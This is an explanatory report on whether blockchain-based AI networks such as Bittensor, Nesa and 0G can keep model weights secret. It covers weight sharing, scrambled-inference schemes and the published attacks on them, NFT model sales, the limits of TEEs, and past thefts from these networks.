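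Bittensor is a blockchain that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for work on AI. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Its best-known model is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI trained from scratch on subnet 3. The model card *Covenant-72B* mentions more than 20 participants, while Coinlive reports more than 70 nodes. The higher figure covers the whole run, so it may include machines that joined only briefly.

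Anyone who could afford the hardware could join Covenant AI's training run. Own Your Mind, a personal website, gives the minimum for one node as eight B200 GPUs, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. In this kind of training, each participant works on a full copy of the model and sends the others compressed corrections, so the weights could not have stayed secret from the participants. Covenant AI didn't try to hide them. Its *Checkpoint-One* presented an early version while training was still under way, and Coinlive reports that the team released all the weights and intermediate versions under a permissive licence.

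That openness proved useful in April 2026, when Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over how the network was run. TAO fell about 15% as a result, according to Own Your Mind, but the model was unaffected because anyone could keep or re-upload the files. Others took over subnet 3 and renamed it Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes their plan for a model about 14 times as large.

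INTELLECT-3, Hermes 4.3, Covenant-72B and the later Teutonic-I are all on Hugging Face, so networks that avoid central control of training still rely on one company's website to distribute the weights. Ritual, another blockchain project, plans to store models on Arweave instead, where anyone in its network can access them. Nobody seems to have measured what share of these networks' files is on ordinary cloud hosts.

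### When competitors can copy each other

When a network pays for the best model and the weights are open, a competitor can download the leader's files and submit them as its own. Bittensor's subnet 9, an earlier competition to train models, dealt with this by favouring whoever submitted first. Miners put their models on Hugging Face and recorded a hash on the blockchain, which gave each submission a public timestamp.

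Suppose Alice submits a model with an error of 2.000, and Bob submits an identical copy the next day. Before comparing them, the validators reduce the earlier model's error by a small margin, say 0.5%, to 1.990. Bob's copy loses, so he earns nothing. He can still start from Alice's weights, but he gets paid only if he improves them enough to bring the error below 1.990, which is what the subnet is designed to encourage.

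Bittensor's documentation usually uses "weights" to mean the scores that validators give miners, which can confuse readers. Bittensor's "commit-reveal" feature encrypts those scores for a while so that lazy validators can't copy them, but it doesn't hide any model.

Some subnets divide the model itself. Connito AI's *Subnet 102* describes a network that trains a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. Different miners train different groups of parts, and validators combine their contributions. This lets people with smaller machines take part, but it doesn't keep the model secret from whoever combines the parts. Pluralis's Unextractable Protocol Models are meant to solve that problem.

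### Nesa's encrypted files

*On-Chain Model and AIVM Repository*, from the blockchain company Nesa, describes a plan for storing closed models. The files go on IPFS and Arweave, while the blockchain holds descriptions, version numbers and pointers to the files. The owner of a private model encrypts it before uploading it and sends the keys, off the blockchain, to the nodes that are allowed to run the model.

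This is much like Ali and colleagues' protocol, except that the owner delivers the keys privately, so a thief cannot collect wrapped keys from the ledger. Approved nodes can still keep the weights after decrypting them. The plan is evidence of what Nesa intends, and it lists no closed model that the system protects.

Nesa also promotes a technique it calls equivariant encryption. Nesa's *Equivariant Encryption (EE)* promises to hide users' inputs, the intermediate results and the model's outputs at close to normal speed, but it does not promise to hide the weights.

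*Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, which relies on secretly reordering the model's vocabulary. The user's computer swaps each token for another according to a secret list. The server runs a version of the model that follows the same list, and the user's computer translates the answer back. Buban and colleagues, who work at Nesa, argue that the technique is secure because the number of possible lists is huge.

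That number is a poor guide to security. A newspaper cryptogram, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet people solve it with a pencil. They look for patterns that the swap leaves unchanged, such as how often each letter appears, instead of trying the keys one by one.

Language models leave patterns too. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes an attack on shuffled vocabularies that uses the row of numbers a model stores for each token. Suppose the public version of a model has these rows:

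- "cat": (3, 1, 2)
- "dog": (5, 4, 9)

The server's version has shuffled both the tokens and the columns:

- token 17: (9, 5, 4)
- token 88: (2, 3, 1)

The attacker sorts the numbers within each row. Token 17 and "dog" both become (4, 5, 9), while token 88 and "cat" both become (1, 2, 3), so the attacker knows what both tokens mean. The paper proposes a scheme, AloePri, which also adds noise to the weights to make such attacks harder.

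The matching attack needs a public copy of the model or a similar one. Most models on these networks are public or build on public ones, so an attacker would often have one. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes another attack, which recovered text from shuffled intermediate values by trying likely next tokens and comparing the results. The paper also breaks a more thorough scrambling method that reuses its secret settings.

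None of these attacks targets Nesa's exact scheme, and no outsider seems to have published a test of it. Until someone does, it is safer to treat equivariant encryption as scrambling than as encryption like AES. Even if the scheme hid prompts perfectly, a server with a relabelled vocabulary would still hold working weights.

### Selling a model as a token

0G, a company that runs a blockchain for AI, wants to give each model or AI agent one owner at a time. It uses non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique blockchain entries that their owners can sell. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for NFTs with private data attached, which can include a model's weights. Michael Heinrich, 0G's chief executive, co-wrote it with three others.

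The blockchain holds only hashes and wrapped keys, and the encrypted data is stored elsewhere. The proposal and 0G's *ERC-7857 Standard* together describe how Alice would sell Bob a model.

1. Alice sends the encrypted weights and their key to a TEE.
2. The TEE decrypts the weights, picks a new key and encrypts them again.
3. It wraps the new key under Bob's public key.
4. It signs a statement containing the hashes of the old and new files.
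5. Bob signs a message to confirm that the new file is available.
6. The smart contract checks both signatures, makes Bob the owner and publishes the wrapped key.

This fixes a weakness in Ali and colleagues' protocol, in which Alice could take Bob's money and post random bytes instead of the key. Here, the TEE checks that the wrapped key opens the right file, which protects Bob from that trick as long as the TEE is secure.

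0G claims much more than this in its profile of AIverse, a marketplace for these tokens, where it writes that after a sale "The seller loses it completely." But a dishonest seller can keep the weights. Alice had them before she encrypted them, and changing the key doesn't erase the copy on her disk. Bob also gets full access, so he can copy the weights before selling the token to Carol. The token records only who owns the model, so Carol can't use it to find out how many other people have copies.

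The standard also lets an owner give someone permission to use a model without receiving its data. This would be real access control, but it depends on a "Sealed Executor", a protected environment that checks permissions and runs the model. Wu and colleagues call this component crucial but leave its design out of the standard. They suggest that a trusted company, a TEE or homomorphic encryption could provide it.

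0G's documentation shows a function called executeSecure for this purpose. *Sealed Executor Protocol*, an entry in a programming contest, reports that the function is missing from 0G's public code and offers a substitute that runs on Phala's cloud service. A contest entry is weak evidence, but anyone can check the claim against the code.

The standard's sample code is also incomplete. It has an ordinary transfer function that makes Bob the owner without giving him a key. Anyone Alice has permitted to use the model keeps that permission after she sells it, until Bob removes them.

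### What people sell on AIverse

The AIverse marketplace opened on 0G's main network in March 2026, according to a 0G press release (2026). Users create agents by choosing a name, a backstory and a personality. 0G's profile of AIverse lists storing the agents' data on 0G's own network as "in progress" and running the agents there as "planned".

The data is probably small. The sample code in 0G's documentation rejects anything above 10 megabytes, which is enough for instructions and settings but not for a language model's weights. A compact language model of 4 gigabytes is about 400 times that limit. AgentDeed's *Sell the model. Lose the access*, a demonstration of the same standard, uses a 142.6-megabyte adapter. An adapter is a set of changes that customises a public model, so a thief would gain only the customisation.

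The security company Halborn (2026) audited AIverse in January. One engineer spent five days on it and found seven problems, none of them critical or high-risk. The most serious was that the contract kept the extra money when a customer overpaid. Another was that the setting meant to reject old proofs had no effect. AIverse fixed both. 0G's press release cites the audit under the heading "Security-First Approach", but Halborn examined only the smart contracts, not the TEE, the storage or the keys. 0G's documentation lists outside security assessments of its standard as "coming soon".

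### What runs inside the TEEs

0G also sells access to language models. In May 2026, 0G (2026) announced its "first proprietary AI model", 0GM-1.0, which runs inside a TEE. It is a customised version of Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6. The TEE hides users' prompts from the machine's owner, but the weights are not secret, because 0G has published them on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use them.

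The same is true of a much larger model, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. 0G (2026) reports that the service has run it inside a TEE since 3 September. GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters, so the technique works at close to the size of Alice's model. 0G presents the benefit as privacy for prompts.

For other models, the TEE covers much less. When a customer uses DeepSeek V4 Pro through 0G, the model runs on Alibaba's cloud. 0G (2026) calls this TeeTLS and acknowledges that it gives a smaller guarantee. A TEE proves where 0G sent the request and that the connection was secure, but it doesn't cover the machine that runs the model.

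0G's *Decentralized AI Compute* advertises more than a hundred models, including Claude and Gemini. On its Chinese-language site, 0G says it reaches closed models only through officially authorised channels and uses TeeTLS to verify the route, so the listing doesn't mean that Anthropic and Google have given the network their weights.

| Model | Parameters | What the network does | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
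| INTELLECT-3 | 107 billion | Prime Intellect trained it | Public |
| Hermes 4.3 | 36 billion | Psyche's contributors did its later training | Public |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Bittensor miners trained it | Public |
| 0GM-1.0 | 35 billion | 0G customised it and runs it in a TEE | Public |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 0G's network runs it in a TEE | Public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0G forwards requests to Alibaba | Public |
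| Claude and Gemini | Not disclosed | 0G forwards requests to official channels | Closed, and not on 0G's network |

NEAR AI, part of the NEAR blockchain project, runs a similar service. NEAR AI promises support for "both open and closed models" in *Don’t Trust. Verify*, while its *Confidential Inference Cloud* offers to run "frontier open models" in TEEs. Support for a closed model may only mean forwarding requests to its developer, as 0G does. The more than 100 million users NEAR AI cites are the combined total for the companies that helped it test the service, so the figure doesn't show how many people use its TEEs.

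### One supplier behind several networks

Some of these networks depend on one another for software. NEAR AI built its first TEE service with a toolkit from Phala, a network that specialises in confidential computing, and Lit Protocol's new key service runs on Phala's software. Phala also lists 0G as a customer.

Much of this work relies on dstack, open-source software that sets up protected virtual machines. Dstack gives each application keys that depend on its code, so altered code can't get the original's keys. *Verifying TEE Applications* explains that dstack treats the application's developers and administrators as possible attackers, but assumes that its own operating system, key service, gateway and governance contracts work correctly. A serious flaw in one of these components could therefore expose secrets on several networks.

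The hardware is another shared weakness. 0G's *Inference Provider* requires a machine with Intel's TDX and NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs. TDX is one of the TEEs that TEE.fail broke, and WireTap affected Phala's own network. Both attacks need physical access to the machine. 0G participants may have that access, because 0G invites anyone with suitable GPUs to join and earn money, and they may keep the machine in their own building.

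0G makes these participants lock up a deposit, which they can lose for misbehaving. The deposit can discourage wrong answers, because other people can detect them. It does much less to deter someone from reading the weights from their own machine's memory, because the model still gives correct answers and nobody else sees the theft.

### Two thefts of money

In May 2024, someone uploaded a tampered version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. When people who had installed that version unlocked their wallets, it sent their keys to thieves. The thieves took about $8 million from users' wallets before Bittensor's developers stopped transactions on its blockchain in July.

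Only money was at stake, but the method could also work against closed weights. If an approved node on a network like Nesa's installed a tampered package, the package could send out the model key as easily as a wallet key. A TEE would help because the tampered package would fail attestation, unless the model's owner had unknowingly approved it.

An attacker broke into 0G's systems on 5 December 2025 through a flaw in Next.js, a common tool for building websites, according to the 0G Foundation's account as reported by Coinlive. One of the machines 0G rented from Alibaba Cloud held a private key that could withdraw money from a rewards contract. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, dates the theft to 11 December. The attacker took 520,010 of 0G's tokens and smaller sums in other currencies.

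The attacker also reached machines behind other services, including 0G's computing service and AIverse. The foundation said that the blockchain and users' funds were unaffected, and it confirmed only financial losses. It is unclear from its account whether the attacker could read models or agents' private data on those machines. AIverse had not yet opened on the main network, so there was probably little of value to take. Still, the break-in shows that a network with many independent participants can depend on one company's web server and a key stored on one rented machine.

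### Has any network kept valuable weights secret?

No network described here has a public track record of keeping valuable closed weights secret from its own operators. The largest models these networks run are open, and the weights of the leading closed models they advertise stay with hosts chosen by the models' developers. The private agents on AIverse are new and mostly small. Thieves have therefore had little reason to try, so the absence of reported weight thefts is weak evidence that the protection works.

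To build a convincing record, a network would need to run a closed model that people would pay a lot to copy. The model would have to run for at least a year on machines whose owners have no right to see the weights. The network would have to publish every version of the approved software and an attestation from each machine, so outsiders could confirm that no operator ran the model unprotected. Independent testers would also need permission to open some of the machines and attack them.

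Even then, someone who stole the weights might not reveal it. Giving each operator's copy its own fingerprints, as in Sentient's OML, could help trace a copy that someone sold or offered to the public, but not one used in private.

A network could also test its protection by hiding the private key to a wallet containing $1 million among a model's weights and protecting the file like any other. Anyone who extracted the weights and found the key could take the money, and the blockchain would show the withdrawal. If the money were still there after a year, that would be some evidence that extracting the weights costs more than $1 million. The evidence would be weaker if the model were worth $100 million, because a thief might leave the money alone to avoid revealing that the protection had failed.
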